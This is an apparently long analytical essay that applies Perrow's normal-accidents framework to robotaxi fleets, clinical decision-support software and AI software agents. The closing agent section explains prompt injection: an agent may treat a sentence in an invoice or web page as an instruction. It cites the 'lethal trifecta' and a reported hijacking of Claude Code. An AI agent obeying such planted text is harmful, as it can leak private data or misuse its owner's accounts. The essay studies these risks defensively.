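Waymo claims, based on its own comparisons, that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The reports don't include the miles each fleet has driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

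The injury figures are more informative than death figures could be. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. In December 2025, Waymo reported more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, over which human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash. Even several times that distance would allow only a rough comparison of Waymo's fatal crash rate with that of human drivers.

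A comparison with human drivers also has to use similar roads and weather. Waymo can suspend its service in a storm, when many human drivers still have to travel, so its record leaves out some of the most difficult miles.

If Waymo's figures are roughly right, replacing human drivers with its cars would prevent many injuries. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they don't all start making the same one at once. We can't tell from an average per mile whether the cars' failures would happen one at a time or all together.

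### What the cars in a fleet share

Waymo's cars run closely related software and use the company's maps. When they need help, they contact the same pool of remote assistants over mobile networks. Perrow would have called all of these common-mode connections.

Three recalls show how one fault can affect the whole fleet. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so a recall doesn't require taking them to a garage. The numbers below count all cars that had the recalled software, and only a few are known to have malfunctioned.

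| Fault | Cars recalled | Known events | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 police citations, no collisions | New software, November 5–17, 2025 |
| Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | One empty car, April 20, 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive, the same day |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 entries, April and May 2026 | A pause in freeway driving, then new software in June |

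The school bus fault is the best example of complexity in Perrow's sense. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to NHTSA, the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while children might still be crossing. The feature had not caused this before the release.

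Updating every car took eight weeks from the first known event, on September 22. The flood fault took much less time to contain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected deep water on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down and carried on. That day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the whole fleet away from similar roads when flooding was likely. The connection that spreads a fault through a fleet can therefore also spread a repair, whereas no one can correct millions of human drivers this way. But the repair was incomplete. *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reports that another robotaxi drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta in May and got stuck.

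The construction zone fault has been harder to fix. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at recognising closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. By June 29 every affected car had new software.

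On November 5, three more Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended its freeway service in every other market. The company said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

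The repeated entries into construction zones in different cities suggest a weakness in the software rather than a few unlucky decisions, although three human drivers might also follow each other into a closed lane. The June remedy included giving remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. This is a sensible safeguard, but it makes the cars more dependent on the assistants they share.

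### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and many traffic lights went dark. A filing by Waymo (2026) to the state's utilities regulator gives the clearest account of what the robotaxis did. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car would request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. This caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at the junctions, which added to the traffic. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or send them back to their depots.

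The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during those 11 hours. In more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) description of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

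Most of the cars handled most of the junctions. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post Waymo published three days later. The difficulty arose when hundreds of cars together made a request that is harmless when one car makes it.

A modest increase in requests can cause long waits once the assistants have no spare capacity. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer one request a minute. If the cars send 18 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If they send 25, the queue grows by five each minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant. These numbers are invented, and Waymo declined to tell the city how many assistants it has for each car.

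The delays could also have compounded, because a waiting car blocks others, which may then need help too. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent. Smith was speculating about the causes before Waymo had explained them, but the point about freeing particular cars first doesn't depend on what caused the jams.

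Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble. If he was right, Waymo had slack that it didn't use, as FirstEnergy did before the 2003 blackout.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue, but it gives the fleet another shared component. If staff marked the wrong area, or the right one too late, every car there would have the same wrong information.

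Mobile networks are another possible weak point. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile service, although Waymo blamed the number of requests, not lost connections, in its filing. A clearer case occurred in August 2023, when about ten cars from Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its robotaxi service, blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its contact with the cars.

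### Fireworks and floods in 2026

The next large stranding in San Francisco followed the fireworks on July 4, 2026. Robotaxis got caught in heavy traffic as the crowds went home, and some apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to remove them. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) is based on news reports and videos and doesn't give the number of stranded cars. Two other robotaxis caught fire after driving over fireworks, but nobody was hurt.

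In the July stranding, the cars had similar batteries and were stuck in the same traffic, so their reserves ran out at about the same time. This explains the stranding without a software update or network failure. An empty battery is also harder to deal with than an unanswered request, because the car can't move when help arrives.

On November 18, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand based on the forecast, but at least two cars still got stuck in San Francisco, one of which blocked traffic at a flooded junction. The company paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). For the next storm, it suspended the service before the rain arrived, from 4 a.m. on November 23, after city officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, according to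 ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

These pauses are a form of slack, because a taxi company can stop taking passengers. They disrupt the city little while people have buses, ordinary taxis and their own cars. If many people gave those up, a pause could leave them without transport in an emergency. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency planning that accounts for such mass dependence.

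### Independent and shared failures

A calculation with made-up figures shows why a fleet's average record can hide the risk of a mass stoppage. Suppose a company runs 4,000 cars around the clock, and each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in any hour.

If the cars fail independently, the average number of stops is 4,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.4 an hour, or one every two and a half hours. The chance that at least 100 cars stop in the same hour is about 1 in 10<sup>198</sup>.

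Suppose that 1 percent of each car's failure rate comes from a cause that stops every car at once. The chance of that event in any hour is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million, so it would happen about once every 114 years on average. If the shared part is 10 percent, it would happen ten times as often.

| Share of the failure rate with a common cause | Average stops per hour | How often the whole fleet stops |
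|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | Practically never |
| 1 percent | 0.4 | Once in 114 years |
| 10 percent | 0.4 | Once in 11 years |

The average is the same in all three rows. In a million hours, the second fleet has about 400,000 stops, and 4,000 of them happen in a single hour. A regulator who looked only at the average could not tell this fleet from one whose cars fail independently.

Making each car more reliable makes fleet-wide stops less frequent only if it also reduces the shared causes. Suppose engineers eliminate every independent failure in the second fleet. The average falls by 99 percent, to 0.004 stops an hour, but the whole fleet still stops once in 114 years. Doubling the number of cars wouldn't make fleet-wide stops more frequent, but each one would leave 8,000 cars in the road instead of 4,000.

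Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, after the Greek letter they use for the shared fraction. It is too simple for real fleets, because most shared causes are local. The power cut in San Francisco did not affect cars in Phoenix. But smaller shared failures are far more common than a reader might infer from the table. In the 11 months after the power cut, San Francisco alone had the July stranding and the November floods.

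A company can reduce the shared fraction by running different software versions in different parts of its fleet, or by giving each city its own remote assistants. The first measure would give engineers more versions to test, and the second would prevent assistants in a quiet city from helping in a busy one.

### When stopping isn't safe

SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a car should reach when it can't finish its trip. At level 4 the car has to reach this state by itself, while at level 3 a person has to be ready to take over.

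Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. If a car waits in a moving lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the more accurate label, because the car still depends on a person to finish the job. The distinction also matters for Perrow's chart, because a level 4 fleet should be able to clear the road without its assistants, and losing them would therefore do less harm.

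The SFCTA reports that during the power cut, at least three stopped Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires. One of these was the substation fire that had caused the power cut, so the fire had indirectly obstructed the firefighters trying to put it out. Perrow lists this sort of feedback loop as a sign of complexity.

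Emergency workers also had trouble reaching anyone who could help. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's special hotline 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests for help from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline.

Before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, San Francisco officials had recorded dozens of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and blocking traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Most of those cases involved isolated cars. The ambulance delay shows that even a few stopped cars can matter, but a street full of them would be much harder to clear.

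Requiring cars to pull over would help, but moving can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later recalled 950 cars. The robotaxi should have stayed still, whereas many of the cars at the dark junctions needed to move. A single rule for the whole fleet will sometimes be wrong, and people may not have time to correct it car by car.

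In an earthquake or a large fire, traffic lights and mobile networks might fail, roads might be blocked, and thousands of people might try to leave, all at once. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could then obstruct emergency crews. That has not happened, and the SFCTA account of December 20 mentions no deaths from the delays, so it would be wrong to count this possible disaster as part of the safety record. But it could result from the same types of failure that have already occurred, under worse conditions.

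A stopped fleet is complex but less tightly coupled than a moving car. Waymo had almost an hour between the surge in requests and its decision to suspend the service. Staff could tow cars, officers could direct traffic, and ambulances could sometimes take another route. A larger reserve of assistants and a rule for suspending the service early would loosen the coupling further.

### Faulty and malicious updates

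An update that affects how cars move is more dangerous than one that makes them stop. The school bus fault, an example of a bad update, caused no collisions. The cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses, which limited the danger. A fault in braking or steering could remove that protection.

Companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few cars first, which gives engineers time to notice the fault before it reaches every car. Waymo installed its school bus fix over 12 days. Gradual updates work best for catching faults that appear often. The release that caused the school bus problem was dated August and went out widely in mid-September, about a week before the first known event. A fault that appears only in heavy snow could spread through the whole fleet during the summer.

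A malicious update could be worse, because an attacker could design it to avoid these checks. For example, the harmful code could stay inactive until a set time, by which point every car might have it. Installing updates only in parked cars wouldn't help, since the code could activate once they were moving.

No attacker is known to have caused a mass crash of driverless cars in this way. The closest evidence comes from ordinary cars. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a Jeep's mobile connection to disable its transmission on a highway while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The test showed that someone could interfere with a moving car from far away, but it did not show that an attacker could get a harmful update past a company's security and onto thousands of cars.

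The possible harm is large enough to matter even if the chance is small. Suppose half of a fleet of 4,000 cars are moving when the harmful code takes effect, and one in 20 of those crashes and kills one person. That would kill 100 people within minutes, roughly the number of passenger deaths Perrow treated as a catastrophe. The true proportion of fatal crashes could be much lower, because many city trips are slow and other drivers would try to get out of the way. It could be higher on freeways.

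Remote assistants are a less direct route for an attack if the cars can reject dangerous advice, which gives them some protection against a bad or compromised assistant. Smith raises the possibility that, during the power cut, the cars would not accept anything the assistants could recommend. An update could remove the protection against bad advice by changing the software that rejects it.

The best safeguard would therefore be one that updates can't change, such as a separate emergency brake with its own sensors and fixed software. It would serve the same purpose as the independent shutdown system in a chemical plant. The Tempe car had such a system, but it was off. A company that keeps one on has to accept some unnecessary braking and make sure the emergency brake and the driving system don't interfere with each other.

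Without that separation, a fleet of moving cars that all accept the same update belongs in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant and has some catastrophic potential. This placement is less certain than the others because it depends on an accident that nobody has seen. The mass stoppages are well documented, but so far they have mostly caused delays.

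## Clinical decision support: does a human decision keep coupling loose?

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, who then decides what to do. It ranges from simple warnings about drug interactions to language models that comment on a diagnosis. Nothing happens to the patient until the clinician acts, so the coupling can be loose even when the software's reasoning is opaque. This depends on the clinician checking the advice, and experiments show that people often accept advice that is wrong.

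### Complexity with time to think

Medicine is complex in Perrow's sense. Organs affect each other in ways nobody can see directly, so clinicians must infer what is wrong from symptoms and test results. Treatments also interact. For example, the heart drug digoxin becomes more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low, and a diuretic prescribed by another doctor can lower it. In hospitals, shared laboratories, crowded wards and changes of shift add to the complexity.

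Much of medicine also has slack. A doctor treating chronic back pain can order another test, ask a colleague, or try one treatment and change it a few weeks later. An ordinary clinic therefore belongs fairly close to a university on Perrow's chart.

Perrow later added hospitals to his complex, tightly coupled systems, but only tentatively. In *Accidents, Normal*, he describes hospital procedures and medical equipment as risky systems "only now being recognized as possibilities", and he doesn't say which procedures. According to the AHRQ summary of *Normal Accidents*, hospitals qualify because people have to complete some processes within a certain time after starting them.

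That description fits an operation or a resuscitation, but not everything that happens in a hospital. A surgeon can't pause an operation for a week, but can often take a week to decide whether to operate. It is therefore more useful to analyze each decision that the software informs than the hospital as a whole.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, leaves clinicians much less time to act than back pain does. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality. Many American hospitals use software that scores every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic medical records, released one such model in 2018.

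In a 2021 paper, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan evaluated that model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.77 to 0.83, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US institute that supported the research. The model missed 67 percent of the stays with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. By these figures, about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

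The model also added little to what clinicians already knew. Only 7 percent of the sepsis cases were ones that the model caught and clinicians had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that accuracy fell from 87 percent to 63 percent with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent with only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

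This is a common-mode connection between the software and the people it advises. If the doctor has not thought of sepsis, the model is less likely to detect it, so the two tend to miss the same patients.

Staff had no trouble doing without the model. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Nurses and doctors could still look for sepsis in the usual ways, which were, in Perrow's terms, an available substitute for the model. This is good evidence that this kind of advice was loosely coupled to treatment.

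In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. When the new model was right, it usually identified sepsis one to seven hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising it.

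False alarms are still a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case beginning in the next 12 hours. The right threshold also ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so neither could safely copy the other's setting.

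Wong and colleagues point out a possible feedback loop in their results. Their definition of sepsis depended partly on whether a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the prediction look correct. They found no increase in recorded sepsis after the new version came into use, so the effect was probably small.

The study did not test whether the new model saves lives. There is better evidence for a different system, TREWS, which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. A study at several hospitals linked TREWS to lower sepsis mortality. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits this early involvement of staff, but notes that TREWS also differs from Epic's model in its training data and in what it predicts.

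### Language-model advice in Nairobi

Language models can comment on almost any diagnosis. Researchers have mostly tested them on written cases and simulated patients, and *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) notes that fewer studies have used real patient information or realistic clinical settings. Some of the best evidence from real patient care comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

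Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit, such as after the clinician enters a diagnosis. A green tick means the model flagged no problems. A yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to read. A red warning opens automatically, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can still disagree.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Penda and OpenAI employ most of the researchers, so they had an interest in a good result.

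A randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), then measured patient outcomes. It included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23 percent, but the plausible range ran from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. They attributed no serious harm to the tool.

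The two results are compatible, because many errors in primary care do no lasting damage. Most patients get better anyway, and those who don't can return. This slack protects patients from a clinician's mistakes, but it also makes the benefit of preventing those mistakes hard to measure. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) also reports that decisions improved in the randomised trial.

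Some patients probably did benefit. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have missed an infant's possible heart defect. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. The advice was useful because there was still time for a second opinion.

Timing mattered in less serious cases too. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. The conversation had made the decision harder to reverse, even though no medical emergency had reduced the slack, so Penda moved the check earlier.

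Testing also revealed a small interaction of the kind Perrow described. If a red warning appeared while a clinician was still typing, acknowledging it made the software check the unfinished notes, which could produce another red warning. Each part worked as intended, but together they caused a cycle of pop-ups. Engineers found the problem before the tool's general release and changed what triggered a check.

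### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. The Penda studies measured the overall effect of mostly good advice. Researchers would have to deliberately give clinicians bad advice to measure how well they catch it.

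In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
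|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose the software is wrong about 50 mammograms out of 1,000. If inexperienced radiologists judged those 50 as accurately as the ones the software got right, they would miss about 10 of the mistakes. At the accuracy they showed when the software was wrong, they would miss about 40. The hospital would still have a person approving every result, but would lose most of the protection it expected from that person.

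The experiment probably overstates the problem in everyday practice, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong and no real patient depended on the answer. But a product that is wrong only once in several hundred cases could make people less watchful than one that is often wrong.

Other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved diagnoses, but wrong advice made them less accurate than no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which an advanced language model swayed physicians even when it was wrong. Training may help, since more advanced trainees were much less susceptible in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk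 Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, though only about 20 took part.

One trial in real care found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who had not. A classification program could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. But the researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial can't show how many errors the physicians would have caught.

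Ignoring the software is the opposite problem. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. People who dismiss nearly every alert to avoid false alarms also lose the benefit of the correct ones. Penda had a milder version of this problem with an earlier tool that clinicians had to open themselves. The clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits and often did not act on its correct advice.

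### What makes a check count as slack

If a clinician always approves the system's advice, the approval is not a buffer, because it lets wrong advice through. A clinician's approval counts as slack in Perrow's sense only if the clinician has time, independent information and the authority to refuse.

Time is central to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software to regulate as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress exempted some decision support from the definition of a device in 2016. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace, and it must work with ordinary medical information. It must also support a health professional's judgement instead of replacing it, and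 let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA considers this last condition impossible to meet in an emergency, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time.

Several pairs of examples in the guidance differ mainly in how much time there is:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease | Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
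| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends a course of care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements |

Alarms for sepsis and stroke are also devices under the guidance, so the FDA oversees them, but hospitals can still use them. The FDA's line between devices and other software roughly follows Perrow's coupling axis, though other parts of the test, such as the rule about images, have little to do with slack.

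Independent information is harder to guarantee. A clinician at Penda can examine the patient, while the model has only the notes. The clinician has also usually written down a diagnosis before the model comments on it, so the model acts as a second opinion. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw a suggested answer before settling on their own. They could see the image too, but the suggestion seems to have influenced how they read it.

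The FDA relies heavily on explanation. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they tested it on and which of the patient's details are missing. This should help a clinician notice when the advice doesn't suit a patient. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, and that people defer to software more when its advice is harder to verify. A quick, separate test may therefore be a better safeguard than a detailed explanation from the software.

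Health-care providers have doubts about their ability to judge these tools. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their products. A doctor who can't evaluate a model may still recognise that one piece of advice is wrong. But if the groups are right, hospitals shouldn't count on doctors to find a fault that appears only across many patients.

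Clinicians can lose the practical authority to reject an AI's advice without any change in the rules. If a hospital expects radiologists to read twice as many scans because they have AI, or asks them to justify every disagreement with it, agreeing becomes the easiest way to get through the day. A manager could test how well staff check the advice by adding cases with known wrong advice to a training exercise and counting how many they catch. The result would be better evidence of the available slack than a policy stating that a human makes the final decision.

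### Where the coupling tightens

In intensive care, patients can deteriorate within minutes, and their treatments affect each other. A sedative may lower a patient's blood pressure, so staff give another drug to raise it, which may strain the heart. Advice about such a patient can be complex and tightly coupled even though a person carries it out. But intensive care has slack that an ordinary ward lacks, including constant monitoring and a nurse with only one or two patients. Software that adjusted the drugs itself would use up some of this slack, particularly if several programs controlled different drugs.

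Automated insulin delivery already works without approval for each dose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software sets how much insulin a pump gives. If the sensor overestimates glucose, the pump may deliver too much insulin. Nobody can remove the insulin, which keeps lowering glucose for several hours. An alarm that relies on the same sensor may not go off, a problem similar to the one in the Merrimack Valley, where the pressure controls all relied on readings from the wrong pipe.

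Automated insulin delivery has fairly simple interactions, but it is tightly coupled at night and looser during the day. A person who is awake can check their glucose with a finger-prick test and eat some sugar, while someone who is asleep may not have the information or the time to respond. Limiting each dose and automatically stopping the pump when glucose falls both help. People with diabetes also make mistakes when they calculate doses by hand, so tight coupling alone is not a reason to prefer the manual method. The FDA treats even software that only calculates a mealtime dose for a patient as a device, partly because the decision is urgent.

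Prescribing without a doctor removes one check but often leaves others. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. When the renewal is for a tablet someone has taken for years, a pharmacist or the patient usually has days to spot a mistake. A first prescription for a powerful drug leaves less room for error, because nobody yet knows how the patient will react. Coupling would be tighter still if the same software made the diagnosis, chose the drug and sent the order straight to an automated dispenser.

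### Harm spread across many hospitals

Clinical advice does not normally have catastrophic potential in Perrow's sense. A wrong recommendation harms one patient, and the next patient brings another chance to notice the fault. But if many hospitals use the same model, the same fault could harm hundreds of patients without anyone seeing an accident.

Suppose 700 hospitals each admit 10,000 patients a year, and a faulty update causes one extra death for every 10,000 admissions. If 2 percent of patients die anyway, each hospital would have about 201 deaths instead of 200. No hospital could detect that difference, but 700 more people would die each year. The figures are invented, though the number of hospitals is realistic, since 731 were using the second Epic sepsis model in August 2025.

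Such a fault could be hard to find. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest improvement in outcomes in the Nairobi trial would take more than 100,000 patients. A modest harm would be about as hard to detect. A model that caused the same rare mistake everywhere might be easier to catch, but only if someone compared the cases.

Medical equipment has caused harm in this way before. Between 1985 and 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and several died. The machines stayed in use after the first accidents. Each overdose took only moments, but the accidents happened months apart, so the hospitals and the manufacturer had time to prevent the later ones.

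Local training makes a shared fault less likely to affect every hospital in the same way. It also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence of how a model will perform at another, which is why Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the Epic model on its own patients. Those tests would catch large local problems, but finding small ones would require combined records from many hospitals.

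US rules for the newest tools are unsettled. On August 18 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the paper drew hundreds of comments. According to Covington (2026), a law firm, the FDA paper proposes rating each function of a device on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Like Perrow, the FDA would judge the possible harm separately from how the system works. But a rating based on one wrong output could leave out the danger of repeating it in hundreds of hospitals, so the rating should also account for how many patients depend on the same model.

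## Software agents with broad permissions

A software agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself through tools such as a command line, a browser, email or a database. It acts directly, unlike software that gives a doctor advice the doctor can ignore. One agent may only read a calendar, while another built on the same model can delete a company's records. An agent's position on Perrow's chart therefore depends more on what its owner allows it to do than on the model.

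### How an agent works

A language model produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by writing an ordinary program around it, which repeats a cycle:

1. The program sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to search an inbox for invoices.
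3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The cycle starts again with the longer record.

Suppose a company asks its agent to pay a supplier. The agent searches the inbox, opens the invoice, compares it with an order in the company's files and requests a payment. Nobody wrote these steps down beforehand, and the agent may take different ones next time.

To use the inbox or the bank, the program needs a credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that works like a key). The credential determines what the agent is able to do. A manager can write "never delete anything" in the instructions, and the model may take that into account, but it can still delete things if the credential permits deletion.

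### Perrow's checklists

An agent with access to email, files, code and payments has seven of Perrow's eight signs of complexity.

| Sign of complexity | How it applies to the agent |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Only the agent stands between a stranger's email and the company's bank account |
| Common-mode connections | One token may open several systems, and every task depends on the same model |
| Interconnected subsystems | An edit to a supplier's file can change where a payment goes |
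| Limited substitutions | Mostly absent, because staff can do the work by hand |
| Feedback loops | The agent reads the results of its own actions, including its mistakes |
| Interacting controls | Instructions, permissions and filters may come from different companies and conflict |
| Indirect information | Staff may know what happened only from the agent's own summary |
| Limited understanding | Nobody can fully explain why the model chose an action |

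Proximity matters most here, because instructions and data reach a model as the same kind of text. An odd sentence in an invoice can't change what ordinary accounting software does, but an agent may treat it as an instruction. Attackers can exploit this, and an outdated note in a shared folder can have the same effect by accident.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. Each may be harmless alone, but their interaction creates the danger. A tool that opens web pages can supply both of the last two. Filters that judge each action separately can miss such combinations. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports one security researcher's view that the real protection is to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer and restrict its network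 connections.

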